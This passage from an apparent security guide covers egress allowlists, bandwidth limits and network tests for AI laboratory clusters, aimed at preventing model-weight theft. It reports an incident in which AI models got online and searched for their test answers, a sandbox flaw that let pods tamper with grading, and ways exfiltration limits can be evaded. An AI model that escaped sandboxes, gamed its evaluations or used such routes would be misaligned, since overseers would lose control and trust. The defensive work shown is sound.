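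Outbound rules looked worse than inbound ones in the later study. More than 80% of the firewalls let large numbers of internal machines send email directly outside the network, and more than 60% had a rule letting some machines use any service at any destination. Companies at the time often gave staff nearly free access to the internet, so a research cluster with default deny would start from a much better position.

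Both samples were small, and neither was random. The companies had paid for an audit or bought analysis software, so their firewalls may have been worse than average. Wool co-founded AlgoSec, which sells that software. The studies compare different firewalls at a single point in time and don't track how any of them changes as it grows. An old firewall that many administrators have edited may be large and badly configured without its size being the cause.

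The pattern also has a simpler explanation. Wool counts each kind of error once, however many rules contain it, and a longer set of rules has more chances to include each kind. The correlation could therefore appear even if administrators wrote the thousandth rule as carefully as the first. Longer sets of rules are still a risk for a laboratory, because a thief may need only one bad rule. Wool recommends giving a new subnet its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. Separate allowlists for each class of job apply the same idea.

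### Evidence from web pages

The lists that websites send to browsers under a standard called Content Security Policy are closer to an egress allowlist, because they name permitted outside hosts and block the rest. If an attacker inserts code into a page, the browser should refuse to load scripts from any host that the site hasn't listed. This protection fails if a listed host will serve a script that the attacker can control, much as an egress allowlist fails if a permitted host accepts stolen files.

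In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google (2016) searched an index of about 100 billion web pages for these policies and found 26,011 distinct ones. They checked the listed hosts for two common features that would let an attacker run code. Of the 15 hosts that sites listed most often, 14 had unsafe features, although two of the 14 were dangerous only in combination with another setting. At least one unsafe host appeared in 75.81% of all the policies.

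Weichselbaum and colleagues found that very short lists were "still quite safe", but they could bypass 94.8% of the policies at the median length of 12 hosts. They concluded that maintaining a secure list for a complex application is infeasible in practice, and proposed that sites mark each trusted script with a one-time code instead of trusting hosts.

Many of these sites had not taken much care. Among the policies meant to stop inserted scripts, 87.63% also had a setting that largely switched the protection off. A laboratory that reviews its entries is better compared with the 2,437 stricter policies, of which 41.65% listed an unsafe host. That figure is probably an underestimate because the automated search covered only some of the possible problems. These faults concern scripts in a browser, so neither percentage estimates the chance that an AI laboratory's list contains an upload route.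 But a laboratory can make the same mistake as the people who listed these hosts, who knew which companies ran them but often didn't know everything the hosts could do.

The Google study covers a single point in time, but Roth and colleagues tracked how lists changed. The median length stayed fairly stable from 2014 to 2018, while the longest lists passed 200 entries. A stable median does not show that the lists were restrictive, because a short list can include an entry that permits every host.

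Airbnb, for example, began in November 2014 with a list of 17 sites that could supply scripts, in a mode that reported violations without blocking them. By 27 March 2015 the list had 21 sites. The next day, Airbnb changed the policy to permit any site that used HTTPS, which covers most of the web. It made 222 changes to other parts of the policy between May 2015 and December 2017, but any HTTPS site could supply scripts throughout that time. Airbnb first enforced a limited list in January 2018, went back to permitting everything three days later, and tried again successfully in March. The list eventually contained 33 sites.

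The list grew by only four entries before one edit made it nearly meaningless, so counting entries would have missed the most important change in this history. The reasons for the edits were also hard to recover. Roth and colleagues compared 106 of Airbnb's changes with archived copies of its pages and could explain only 25. Airbnb's own staff may have known more, but an administrator who inherits an undocumented allowlist faces a problem similar to the researchers'.

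Other sites gave up on restricting content. Of 449 sites that tested a policy in report-only mode, 130 went on to enforce one. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, tried 29 versions of an enforced policy before returning to report-only mode and then dropping the policy. A laboratory whose list is so strict that it causes constant failures could face the same pressure to abandon default deny, which would leave its network open.

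### A simple model of growth

Ordinary additions can build up quickly if no entries are removed. A laboratory that starts with 20 entries and adds four a month would have 20 + 4t entries after t months, or 164 after three years.

Now suppose that staff also remove 10% of the existing entries each month before adding the new four. After t months the list has 40 − 20 × 0.9^t entries. It levels off near 40, where the 10% removed each month equals the four added. An average entry lasts ten months. Staff would have to remove about 124 entries over the three years, so keeping the list near 40 takes nearly as many decisions to remove entries as to add them.

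A longer list is more likely to contain an upload route that nobody has noticed. If each entry has an independent 5% chance of containing one, the chance that a list of n entries contains at least one is 1 − 0.95^n.

| List | Entries | Average number of unnoticed routes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20 | 1 | 64% |
| After three years, removing 10% a month | About 40 | 2 | 87% |
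| After three years, removing nothing | 164 | 8.2 | Over 99.9% |

The numbers are illustrative. Airbnb's list took about four years to grow from 17 sites to 33, far slower than four a month, but it served one website rather than many researchers. A cluster's list would probably grow fastest at first, while researchers discover what their jobs need, and again whenever the laboratory hires a new team.

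In this model, removing entries alone leaves the risk high, since a list of 40 still has an 87% chance of containing at least one unnoticed route. If narrower entries cut each entry's chance from 5% to 0.5%, the risk for 40 entries would fall to about 18%. At the same 0.5%, a list of 164 entries would have a 56% risk, so length still matters even when reviewers write good rules.

The formula also helps explain why individual requests are hard to refuse. Adding one entry to a list of 20 raises the chance of an unnoticed route by 1.8 percentage points, but adding one to a list of 164 raises it by only about 0.001 points. Each added entry raises the chance by less than the one before, so a researcher who says that one more host will make no difference is nearly right once the list is that long.

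The least realistic assumption is that entries are independent. They often share a cause, since one administrator may import a whole feed, and a reviewer who doesn't realise that one storage host accepts uploads will probably approve the next one too. A single percentage also can't fit every host, because an exact entry for pypi.org is much less likely to have an upload route than an entry for an unfamiliar file-sharing service.

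When unnoticed routes cluster in this way, the chance of having at least one is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either every entry has one or none does, the chance is 5% for a list of any length. The average number of unnoticed routes is still 8.2 for a list of 164 entries, because the average is the same whether or not the entries are independent. Fewer lists would have an unnoticed route, but those that did would have many, so closing one would achieve little.

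The Google study found both kinds of clustering. Ten popular hosts were enough to bypass 68% of the policies, so a fault at one host affected thousands of sites at once. Weichselbaum and colleagues calculated that even if those ten had removed the unsafe features, 66% of the policies could still have been bypassed through other listed hosts.

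## Reviewing requests and removing old entries

A reviewer needs to know what a job is meant to do in order to limit the number of entries and how much each one permits. Researchers often leave the job's purpose out of their requests because, when a job has just failed, they may know little more than the hostname in the error message.

### What a request should contain

| Field | Example of a good answer | Use |
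| --- | --- | --- |
| Job class | Dataset import, on machines without weights | Sets how strict the reviewer should be |
| Exact host | The full hostname in the refusal log | Shows who controls the destination |
| Paths and methods | GET under `/v2/train/` | Lets an intercepting proxy refuse everything else |
| Direction and amount of data | 400 GB in, nothing out | Separates downloads from uploads |
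| Reason, and alternatives tried | The mirror has only an old version | Saves the reviewer from suggesting the same thing |
| Owner | A named person and their team | Gives administrators somebody to ask later |
| End date | The day the download should finish | Removes the entry without another decision |

Software can fill in several of these fields. The proxy already has the job's label and the host it blocked, so its error message can link to a partly completed form.

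Several universities and research services publish their procedures. University of Iowa's *What locations are the data center proxy available?* tells customers to name the machine and the destination, and to request `api.example.com` rather than `*.example.com` if the single host is enough. Oakland University's *Firewall Change Request* describes a form that requires a reason, but requesters have to untick a box marked "Indefinite End Date" before entering an end date. A laboratory should reverse that default. Stanford University's *University Firewall Rule Request Process* lists no end date field.

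These forms record a source and a destination but not whether data goes in or out, so a laboratory's form needs a separate field for that.

The owner of an entry may also leave the organization. SUNY Fredonia assigns a named requestor to every firewall rule and audits the rule annually. At Stanford University, each firewall project names at least two people who can approve changes and maintain the rules. If an entry lists a team as well as a person, someone is still responsible for it after that person leaves.

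Researchers also have to recognise when they need to request a new entry. Platform One's *Egress Allowlist*, the instructions for a US defence department software platform, lists two errors that suggest an entry is missing. One is a certificate error, which most people would blame on the website.

### The order of options

The reviewer tries these options in order and stops at the first that meets the need:

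1. **Use a mirror.** The job gets the item from an internal server, and the list doesn't change.
2. **Import the item once.** A separate machine downloads it, and jobs read the internal copy.
3. **Narrow the rule.** The entry permits an exact host and, if the proxy decrypts traffic, only the necessary paths and methods.
4. **Restrict it to the laboratory's accounts.** A tenant restriction or a substituted credential keeps the job out of other people's accounts.
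5. **Permit it for one project and a limited time.** This is for a host that nobody can narrow any further.
6. **Refuse.** The reviewer gives the reason and, where possible, another way to do the work.

The first two options leave no entry on the research jobs' own allowlist. The next three each add an entry, and a reviewer can combine them. PromptArmor's four questions about a domain can help the reviewer decide how much to narrow an entry. Every entry, even a narrow one, should have an end date.

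By policy, compute nodes on Narval, one of Canada's national research clusters, can't access the internet. University of Alberta's *Narval* tells users who need an exception to explain what they need and why. According to Alliance Doc's *Weights & Biases (wandb)*, jobs on Narval and two other clusters aren't allowed to upload to Google Cloud Storage. The Weights & Biases tracker tries to do so automatically, so a job that uses it may crash at the end of training or freeze until its time runs out.

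The clusters' documentation describes several ways around the problem that don't require opening Google's storage to every job. The tracker can write its results to disk, and the user can upload them from a login node after the job ends. Users can also switch to a similar tracker that works there. Members of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, may use Weights & Biases through a proxy if they log in with the institute's account. Some other groups have arranged with the company to avoid the storage calls.

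The compute nodes on Osaka University's SQUID cluster are offline, but the university's *Can I use wandb on SQUID?* explains that they may reach one experiment tracker, wandb, through a proxy. This exception is simpler for researchers and reasonable on machines without valuable weights, but it leaves an upload route open.

The fifth option depends on keeping each permission within its project. Oracle's *Request for DNS Address to be Added to Outbound Allow List*, by contrast, describes a process in which one approved request lets all of a customer's environments connect to the requested name. This saves repeat requests, but it also gives production systems access that may have been needed only for a test.

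### One dataset, from request to removal

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a model on a public collection of bird recordings stored in an Amazon S3 bucket named `birdsong-open`. The download fails, so the researcher asks the administrators to permit `*.amazonaws.com` for all training jobs, with no end date. That entry would also permit connections to other S3 buckets, including any that someone had set up to steal data.

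**Completing the request.** The exact host in the refusal log is `birdsong-open.s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`. The researcher confirms that the job only reads the files and that they won't change during the project.

The publisher also posts the collection on Hugging Face, which the laboratory mirrors, but that copy is out of date and lacks a third of the recordings. If it were current, the researcher could change the address in the script to the mirror's and would not need the request.

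**Importing the files.** One download is enough, so the reviewer approves an entry for the import machine and none for the training jobs. In a made-up format, the entry looks like this:

```yaml
- host: birdsong-open.s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
  job_class: dataset-import
  project: bird-audio
  methods: [GET, HEAD]
  paths: ["/", "/v2/train/*"]
  owner: r.ahmed, audio team
  reason: "Version 2 is not on the mirror"
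  expires: 2027-01-13
```

The first path is needed because the download tool sends a GET request to `/` to list the bucket's files before fetching them. Without that path, the listing would fail and the researcher would have to submit another access request.

The download takes about 53 minutes at one gigabit per second. Staff then compare the files' checksums with the publisher's, check the licence, scan the files, and put them on read-only internal storage. The researcher changes one line of the script and can start the job that afternoon.

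King's College London places similar limits on risky connections in its environment for sensitive research data. Its *Principal Investigator Acknowledgement* allows access to external services only from a machine set aside for moving data. Temporary internet access covers only the required addresses, has a strict time limit, and needs an administrator to supervise it throughout. It should happen only when the environment holds no sensitive data. Constant supervision would be excessive for one bucket of bird recordings, but an AI laboratory could adopt the other conditions with little effort.

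When the entry expires on Wednesday night, a program deletes it, reloads the proxy's rules and sends a test request from the import machine to confirm that the proxy refuses it. The original access request stays on file with the checksums and the collection's internal location, so the next researcher who wants the collection can find it. If the download had stalled, the entry's owner could have extended the expiry date by pointing to the partial transfer in the log.

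The later options would matter if a single import couldn't meet the need, for example if the publisher added recordings every hour and the experiment needed the newest ones. The reviewer could then let the project's setup jobs use the same host, paths and methods. Without TLS interception, only the publisher's settings would prevent uploads to the bucket.

Allowing access only to buckets owned by the laboratory's accounts wouldn't help, because the publisher owns this bucket. Any endpoint policy that checks ownership would need a read-only exception for it.

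The reviewer would reach the fifth option if the publisher's download tool worked only through S3's shared host and rejected the proxy's certificate. The project could then use the shared host for two days, from an import machine that staff had first wiped and that held nothing else of value. In all of these versions, the reviewer refuses the original request, which covered the whole domain and every training job, but the researcher still gets the recordings.

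### What NIST and PCI DSS require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a widely used catalogue of controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control SC-7(5) requires an organisation to deny inbound and outbound network traffic by default and allow it by exception. The organisation chooses whether to apply the rule at its network boundaries, to particular systems, or both. The accompanying discussion limits the exceptions to connections that are "essential and approved".

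SC-7(4), which covers external telecommunications services, requires the organisation to set a traffic policy for each boundary connection and document every exception, including the need behind it and the "duration of that need". The organisation must also review the exceptions at an interval it chooses and remove those that no longer have an explicit need.

A laboratory could satisfy this wording with little effort by writing all 164 of its destinations into the traffic policy itself and arguing that it had no exceptions to review. Treating each allowlist entry as an exception avoids this and fits the text of SC-7(5).

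SP 800-53 binds US federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them, but not a private laboratory's own research cluster. A laboratory that sells a cloud service to agencies may need authorisation from FedRAMP, a federal programme that sets the intervals NIST leaves open. Cloudaware, a software vendor, says FedRAMP requires these exceptions to be reviewed every 180 days, or sooner if the threat changes. A company seeking authorisation should confirm that figure in FedRAMP's documents. The research cluster would come under these rules only if it were part of the authorised service.

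The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (version 4.0.1, 2024) requires companies to deny all but necessary outbound traffic from systems that handle card data. Companies must review their firewall configurations at least every six months, and assessors check that they have removed or updated any configuration that no longer has a business justification. The accompanying guidance suggests more frequent reviews for networks that change a lot, as a research cluster does.

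Another clause requires approval and a business need for every permitted service, protocol and port, but doesn't mention destinations. Under that clause alone, a company could approve "web traffic on port 443" and permit every website. The separate requirement to allow only necessary traffic rules this out.

Card companies and banks decide who has to comply with PCI DSS. A laboratory that takes card payments for subscriptions may have to comply for its payment systems. Its research cluster is out of scope if it is separated from those systems well enough that even a compromised cluster couldn't affect card data. Without that separation, the standard covers the whole network.

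Other organisations' rules give a sense of what is normal. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2025) covers both the department and its suppliers. The University of Connecticut's *Firewall Policy* (2021, revised February 2026) bans rules that permit everything and lets only the chief information security officer approve very broad ones.

| Rule | Required for an exception or change | Review | Does it bind an AI laboratory's research cluster? |
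| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST SC-7(4) | Need and duration | At an interval the organisation sets | Only if the cluster is part of a federal or FedRAMP system |
| NIST SC-7(5) | Approval | No interval | Same as SC-7(4) |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Approval and business need | Every six months | Only if the cluster could affect card data |
| DWP | Reason, approver, date, outcome and a plan for undoing the change | Every six months | Only if it does work for the department |
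| UConn | Senior approval for broad rules | Yearly | No |

Periodic review alone leaves many dead entries in place. An entry that falls out of use at a random moment stays on the list for another three months on average if reviews are six-monthly, and six months if they are yearly. If four entries a month fall out of use, the list contains on average about 12 dead entries with six-monthly reviews and 24 with yearly ones, even if reviewers catch every one. NIST's duration requirement would be more useful to a laboratory than either review interval, provided that software enforces the end date.

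### Five ways to contain growth

**Version control with two approvers.** The UK's Ministry of Justice keeps a shared file of the domains its cloud platform may contact. According to the ministry's *AWS Network Firewall*, users propose additions through a pull request (a proposed edit that others can inspect first), which the platform team reviews. HMCTS's *BAIS Windows Firewall* describes a similar file at the courts service, where deleting a line also removes the rule from the server. The history of such a file shows who changed each entry and when.

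The ministry's example file lists only domain names, with no owner, reason or end date, so it may not show why an entry was added. An automatic check can reject entries that lack these fields. The system should also regenerate the live rules from the file every day, to overwrite any changes made directly on the proxy.

Two approvers take longer than one, and the second may assume that the first did the checking. PCI DSS's guidance recommends that approvers be independent of the people who manage the configuration. The Ministry of Justice's *How to review MP Environments pull requests* requires only one approval, usually from a teammate, for most changes to users' own systems, but the platform team must review certain files. An egress list should be one of those files. In an emergency, one person on call could permit an exact host for one job for 72 hours, which covers a weekend, and the second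 approver could check the entry on Monday.

**Automatic expiry.** Expiry dates do very little to limit the list if owners renew entries by habit. If a laboratory adds *a* entries per month, each lasts *D* months, and owners renew a share *r* of them at expiry, the list settles at *aD*/(1 − *r*) entries. With four additions per month and three-month terms, the list settles at 24 entries if owners renew 50% of them, 60 if they renew 80%, and 240 if they renew 95%.

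People usually object to expiry dates because an entry could expire in the middle of a long run. Software can reduce this risk by warning the owner two weeks ahead and by comparing the end date with the job's planned finish before the job starts. A permission can also be tied to a single job. At GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, jobs that need outside connections must request them through an option in the job scheduler, according to GWDG's *I cannot contact external servers/services*. A laboratory could extend this by listing a few named hosts in the request and withdrawing access to them when the job ends.

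Renewals also take time. A list of 60 entries with three-month terms needs 20 renewal decisions a month. Longer terms make sense for exact, download-only hosts that a mirror uses every day, because reviewers then have more time for entries that accept uploads.

TheCN's *Firewall Rule Change Policies* lets the learning platform remove a firewall exception after 90 days of inactivity. Some jobs need a host only once a quarter or less, so immediate deletion would break them. It is safer to warn the owner, switch the entry off for a month, and delete it only if nobody objects. Switching it back on should take minutes.

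Checking for inactivity also misses entries that are too broad. A wildcard stays active if jobs use just one of the thousands of names it covers. The proxy log records which names they used, so the same monthly check can list those names as a proposed replacement for the wildcard.

A cap on the number of entries each team can have makes the team consider what it could give up before it asks for more. But it also encourages teams to replace ten exact hosts with one wildcard, which frees nine places while allowing access to more destinations, so wildcards should be banned. A cap can also block a new request that is safer than anything already on the list. To avoid this, reaching the cap can trigger a review of the team's existing entries instead of an automatic refusal. The cap should count services, not hostnames, because a single service such as Hugging Face may need nine hostnames.

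In *Automatic Clean-and-Updated Firewall Ruleset*, a 2019 guest post on the ipSpace blog, the network architect Andrea Dainese proposes charging each application or department for the firewall rules it uses, or limiting their number. Dainese writes that people "tend to release expensive unused resources". In the same design, a database records every connection that each application needs, and security engineers approve each rule. The system rebuilds the whole rule set daily, so an application's rules disappear the day after somebody retires it. Dainese forbids merging rules, which also removes the easiest way to avoid the charge.

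Dainese reports using the approach successfully on several customers' networks but gives no figures. The price is its weak point for an AI laboratory. The University of Louisville charges $390 to set up a custom firewall and $182 a year after that. These fees cover the whole firewall, not each rule, but they give an idea of scale. At $2 an hour for each GPU, $182 pays for about 11 minutes of a 512-GPU run, and no team would give up a useful host to save that. A much higher fee would hurt small teams and give everyone a reason to download files on their laptops.

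The laboratory could instead give each team a fixed number of review hours a quarter, with renewals of broad entries or entries that allow uploads using the most. But expiry and daily rebuilding probably account for most of the benefit in Dainese's design, and a laboratory can adopt both without charging teams or limiting their review hours.

### Signs that the process is failing

Approvals that take seconds are a warning sign, because nobody can look up a host's upload routes that fast, though the reviewer may have studied the host in advance. Stanford University's *Secure Research Lab Network "Menu" of available services* offers ten ready-made sets of rules, so users don't have to work out which hosts a service needs. A request from someone who is already an approver goes through automatically.

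With a menu, the careful work happens when someone writes each item, and an item that is too broad gives too much access every time someone orders it. For example, Stanford's Google Workspace item permits personal accounts as well as the university's, and each order covers every machine in the user's network zone by default. A laboratory's menu should contain only narrow entries for particular job classes, and nobody should be able to approve their own order.

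If people can renew entries without citing evidence, the end dates have become a formality. Anyone requesting a renewal should cite recent use in the log and explain why the original reason still holds. Recent use isn't enough, because an intruder's traffic would also appear in the log.

Outdated names can also be a sign that a list needs review. AI4D-IASC's *External HPC Systems*, the documentation for Trixie, a Canadian research cluster, still lists Cori among the approved destinations, although that US supercomputer closed in 2023. The firewall may be more up to date than the page. Either way, the entry would be easy to remove because the machine no longer exists.

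Long waits do harm even when every decision is right. Oakland University tells applicants to allow at least two weeks for review and three for implementation, and a researcher with a deadline won't wait that long for a dataset. Stanford aims to finish a request within one business day of approving it. That is a more realistic target for a laboratory, though the time should be measured from when the researcher submits the form.

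Unofficial workarounds are harder to see, but they leave traces. A dataset may appear on internal storage with no import record, or a team may start running ordinary training under the job class for image building because that class has more network access. If the proxy refuses the same host for weeks and nobody requests access to it, the cause may be harmless telemetry, or researchers may have stopped asking.

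Pressure can distort reviews. eWeek's *Majority of Firewall Rules Are Improperly Configured, Managed, Survey Finds* (2011) reports a survey by Tufin, which sells software for managing firewalls. Nearly 85% of the administrators said that half of their rule changes later needed fixing because of configuration mistakes. More than 20% knew of someone who had cheated on a firewall audit, though several may have known the same person. These percentages can't support an estimate for an AI laboratory today, because the survey is 15 years old, its results helped to sell Tufin's product, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents.

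The reasons respondents gave for cheating are more useful. They included lack of time, irrelevant audit criteria and fear that the results would make the security team look bad. A laboratory that demands a flawless review every six months from two overworked administrators should expect them to approve some entries without checking them.

### Measuring the process

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
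| --- | --- | --- |
| Median decision time, and the time for the slowest tenth | The slowest tenth takes more than two working days | Menu orders can hide slow decisions on unusual hosts |
| Share of entries with an owner who still works there | Anything below 100% | A team mailbox may count as an owner though nobody reads it |
| Additions against removals each month | Additions exceed removals for three months in a row | Replacing ten exact hosts with a wildcard looks like progress |
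| Share of renewals with evidence of need | Any renewal without it | A job may contact a host it doesn't need |
| Share of requests that a mirror or import satisfies | A steady fall | New projects may need live services |
| Entries that are wildcards or accept uploads | Any increase | Reviewers may have labelled some hosts wrongly |

The thresholds are suggestions, and a laboratory should adjust them after a few months of its own data. The third measure needs the most care when a cluster is new or a team has just arrived, because additions will exceed removals for a time. The last row partly corrects for this because it measures what the entries permit, not just how many there are.

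To check whether the decisions were correct, which these numbers don't measure, a second reviewer can reconsider ten randomly chosen approvals each month without seeing the first reviewer's notes. If a fifth of approvals were too broad, a second reviewer who recognised every bad one would find at least one in about 89% of such samples. The second reviewer should also reconsider some refusals, because a researcher who was wrongly refused may never ask again.

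## Limiting outbound volume and testing that the controls hold

Even careful reviewers will occasionally approve a host without realising that it accepts uploads. A limit on outbound volume slows down a thief who discovers the mistake, and regular tests may help the laboratory discover it first. Tests also catch rules that have silently stopped working.

### How long it takes to copy a model out

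Transfer time is file size divided by connection rate. File sizes are measured in bytes and network rates in bits per second, so the file size must first be converted to bits. A one-terabyte file is eight trillion bits, which takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to send at one gigabit per second.

| Outbound limit, per second | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes | 100 megabytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
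| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 8 seconds |
| 10 megabits | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 23 days | 13 minutes |

Ordinary file compression does little to shrink model weights, but a thief can make the file much smaller by storing each weight less precisely. Many models work almost as well with 4 bits per weight as with 16, which would cut a one-terabyte file to 250 gigabytes. The laboratory should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, not on the file it stores. If that copy is 250 gigabytes and the laboratory wants a theft to take at least 30 days, the limit has to be about 0.8 megabits per second.

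The number of days to aim for depends on how quickly staff would notice and respond. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sorts thefts by speed. A very fast theft finishes before anyone can intervene. A theft that takes days or weeks gives responders a chance to stop it, and one that takes months or years may yield a model no longer worth having.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a realistic example of how long detection can take. Its models got online on 8 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Over those 11 days, a limit of 10 megabits per second would have allowed about 1.2 terabytes out, and a limit of one megabit per second about 119 gigabytes. The models were looking for answers to their tests, not weights, but a laboratory that expects to detect theft within a day should have evidence that it can.

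### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft's

Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold the company's weights, and calls them more experimental than the other measures Anthropic selected. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even after breaking into many of its other systems. It didn't publish the rates.

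Anthropic's limits on outbound volume were useful even while they were still high, because setting them required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic reports that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving model weights to air-gapped networks, if that becomes necessary. The security standard behind these measures was meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but it did not cover state hackers who specifically target the company.

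The SL5 draft, which was written with such states in mind, requires hardware to enforce the limit at the edge of each weight enclave. An attacker who controls a machine can switch off a limit set in its software, but can't make a slow physical link faster. Thiergart and colleagues intend this limit to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft.

The draft's limit depends on the weights being much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave the enclave. Where they aren't, the draft calls for other controls. It also suggests ways to send less:

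- Put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave.
- Remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave.
- Combine detailed results into summaries.
- Send out only the plan of an experiment, and let a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.

### One limit for all destinations

If each destination has a separate limit, the total permitted outbound traffic rises as the allowlist grows. With 40 hosts that all accept uploads and a limit of one megabit per second for each, a thief can send 40 megabits per second and copy a terabyte in 2.3 days. With 164 hosts, copying a terabyte takes less than 14 hours.

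Limits on individual machines have the same weakness. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. At one megabit per second each, they would together send a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Some Kubernetes network plugins can cap a pod's bandwidth, which stops one job from crowding out the others but doesn't limit the total.

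The limit therefore belongs on the link that carries all traffic out of the protected machines. If there are several links, their limits have to add up to the intended total. Traffic over private links to cloud storage counts toward that total, as does traffic that DNS servers, proxies and mirrors send on a job's behalf.

A limit on total volume can still allow short bursts. Suppose the average is capped at one megabit per second, but unused capacity accumulates up to 10 gigabytes. A researcher could then upload 10 gigabytes at full speed, after which the allowance would take about 22 hours to refill. Stealing a terabyte would still take 92 days, compared with 93 if bursts weren't allowed.

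### Why a low limit is hard to keep

Checkpoints are the biggest obstacle to limiting outbound volume. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run, used to restart the run after a failure. It often includes the optimiser's working numbers as well as the weights, so a model with a trillion weights might have a checkpoint of 14 terabytes. Copying that to another data centre at one megabit per second would take about three and a half years.

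The simplest solution is to keep the backup storage inside the limit, so that checkpoints never cross it. A laboratory that needs a copy elsewhere could move encrypted disks, as the SL5 draft requires, or exempt one private link. That link would carry the files a thief wants, so the storage at the far end would need equally strict controls. Training one model across several sites is harder because the sites constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some runs might exchange updates once a day on physical media, but they call the idea speculative.

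Legitimate uploads also vary in size. An experiment tracker may send a few megabytes an hour, while publishing an open-weight model means uploading the whole file at once. Publication can go through a separate machine that never holds unreleased models. For other large transfers, someone has to raise the limit temporarily. Anthropic's rule for access to weights would suit these cases. The employee gives a reason and uses a physical security key, a second person approves, and the permission expires automatically. Without an expiry, exceptions to the limit would accumulate as allowlist entries do. Anthropic's listed next steps included reducing the exceptions to its security controls.

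A limit on outbound traffic also slows downloads, because the downloading machine has to acknowledge the data it receives. If it sends a 60-byte acknowledgment for every two full-sized packets, one megabit per second of outbound traffic supports only about 50 megabits per second of downloads. At that speed, the 400-gigabyte collection of bird recordings would take 18 hours to import instead of 53 minutes. Import machines hold no weights, so they can be exempt from the limit.

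Servers that answer customers' queries can't have a low limit, because some send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. For these, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking whether the model could have produced each answer. It estimates that with this check, stealing a one-terabyte model by hiding it in ordinary answers would take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

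No practical limit on outbound volume protects small secrets. At one megabit per second, a six-kilobyte description of a training method takes a twentieth of a second to send, and 100 megabytes of source code takes 13 minutes. A fine-tuned model can be just as exposed if the laboratory made it by training a small set of additional weights for a public model, because a thief needs only those weights, which may be no larger than the source code. Protecting these files still depends on keeping upload routes closed.

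### Six pods that should have been offline

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training coding agents. The service runs on a shared Kubernetes cluster and made 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. In one live check, the team created six pods labeled as having their outbound traffic blocked, and all six reached the internet.

The label had no effect by itself. A component called the provider creates the pods, and only a patched version of it also installed the firewall rules. That version was used for two large groups of training runs, but the unpatched version had created the six test pods. The namespace already contained 2,540 pods with the same label, all with the rules, so checking only those pods would have missed the problem.

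The provider now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Short-lived containers set up the rules before the sandbox starts, and the sandbox's main container can't change them. After the fix, test connections and DNS lookups gave the right results.

The median time to create a sandbox was 2.2 seconds without network rules and 3.7 seconds with both outbound and inbound rules, so the outbound rules account for only part of the extra 1.5 seconds. An average training run used about 26,000 sandboxes. The delays would total roughly 11 hours per run, but many sandboxes start at the same time, so the run itself would be delayed by less.

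The inbound rules came from another test, in which Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated pod could run commands inside sandboxes whose outbound traffic was blocked. They worried mainly that the pod could tamper with the grading of a task. A pod with internet access could also have requested files from a sandbox and passed them on, because the outbound rules permit replies. Sandboxes now require a secret token and accept connections only from a short list of sources. A test of outbound access should therefore include connections between pods.

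### Checks at start-up

Testing a sample of pods can miss a fault that affects only some of them. If 1% of pods lack their rules, a random sample of six has a 94% chance of including none of them, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires a sample of about 300. Running the check inside every pod avoids this problem.

Arctic-SWE runs such a check at start-up, testing three cloud metadata addresses. One is an IPv6 address, so the test would catch a policy that blocks only IPv4. A failed check ends that attempt at the task, but the training run continues. Sandman's current version also checks outbound access before it grades a solution, and compares the result with the job's declared settings.

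Both checks test what a pod can reach, not whether the command that installed the rules succeeded. A command can fail unnoticed, as happened in the Arctic-SWE run that went 240 steps with its git histories intact. Liu and colleagues had designed each part of the history removal so that a failure would not stop the job, which also left failures unreported.

### Testing every class of job

The start-up check has to be quick, so it can try only a few connections. A fuller test needs a server outside the laboratory that the security team controls. For each job class, the test goes like this:

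1. Create a test pod in the same way as a real job, with the same labels and on the same type of machine. If researchers can create pods in three ways, test all three.
2. Make one connection that the rules permit. If it fails, the network may simply be down, and the later failures would prove nothing.
3. Try to reach the outside server by name and by numeric address, over both IPv4 and IPv6.
4. Look up a random name under a domain that the laboratory owns.
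5. Try the metadata address, and some pods and internal services that this class shouldn't reach.
6. Compare the errors in the pod with the logs on the outside server and on the domain's name server.

The last step matters because a pod can receive an error even though its data got out. For example, a firewall might let a lookup leave the cluster and block only the answer. If anything forbidden succeeds, the cluster should not start any more jobs of that class until someone fixes the fault.

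Classes that lose network access after setup need one more test, in which a pod opens a connection during setup and tries to use it after the run begins. The attempt should fail if the policy change closes existing connections, as it does in the proxy that Zarov and colleagues describe.

Tighter rules can also break legitimate work without an obvious error. Yan and colleagues graded 500 known-correct solutions to programming tasks, and 11 received a different verdict when outbound traffic was blocked. A laboratory should rerun some jobs with known results after it tightens a policy.

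### A harmless upload

The tests above cover hosts that aren't on the list. To find permitted hosts that accept uploads, the security team can open an account at each service under a name unconnected to the laboratory's organisation. A test pod then tries to upload a small file of random data to that account. The team checks the account itself, because an upload may succeed even if the pod reports an error.

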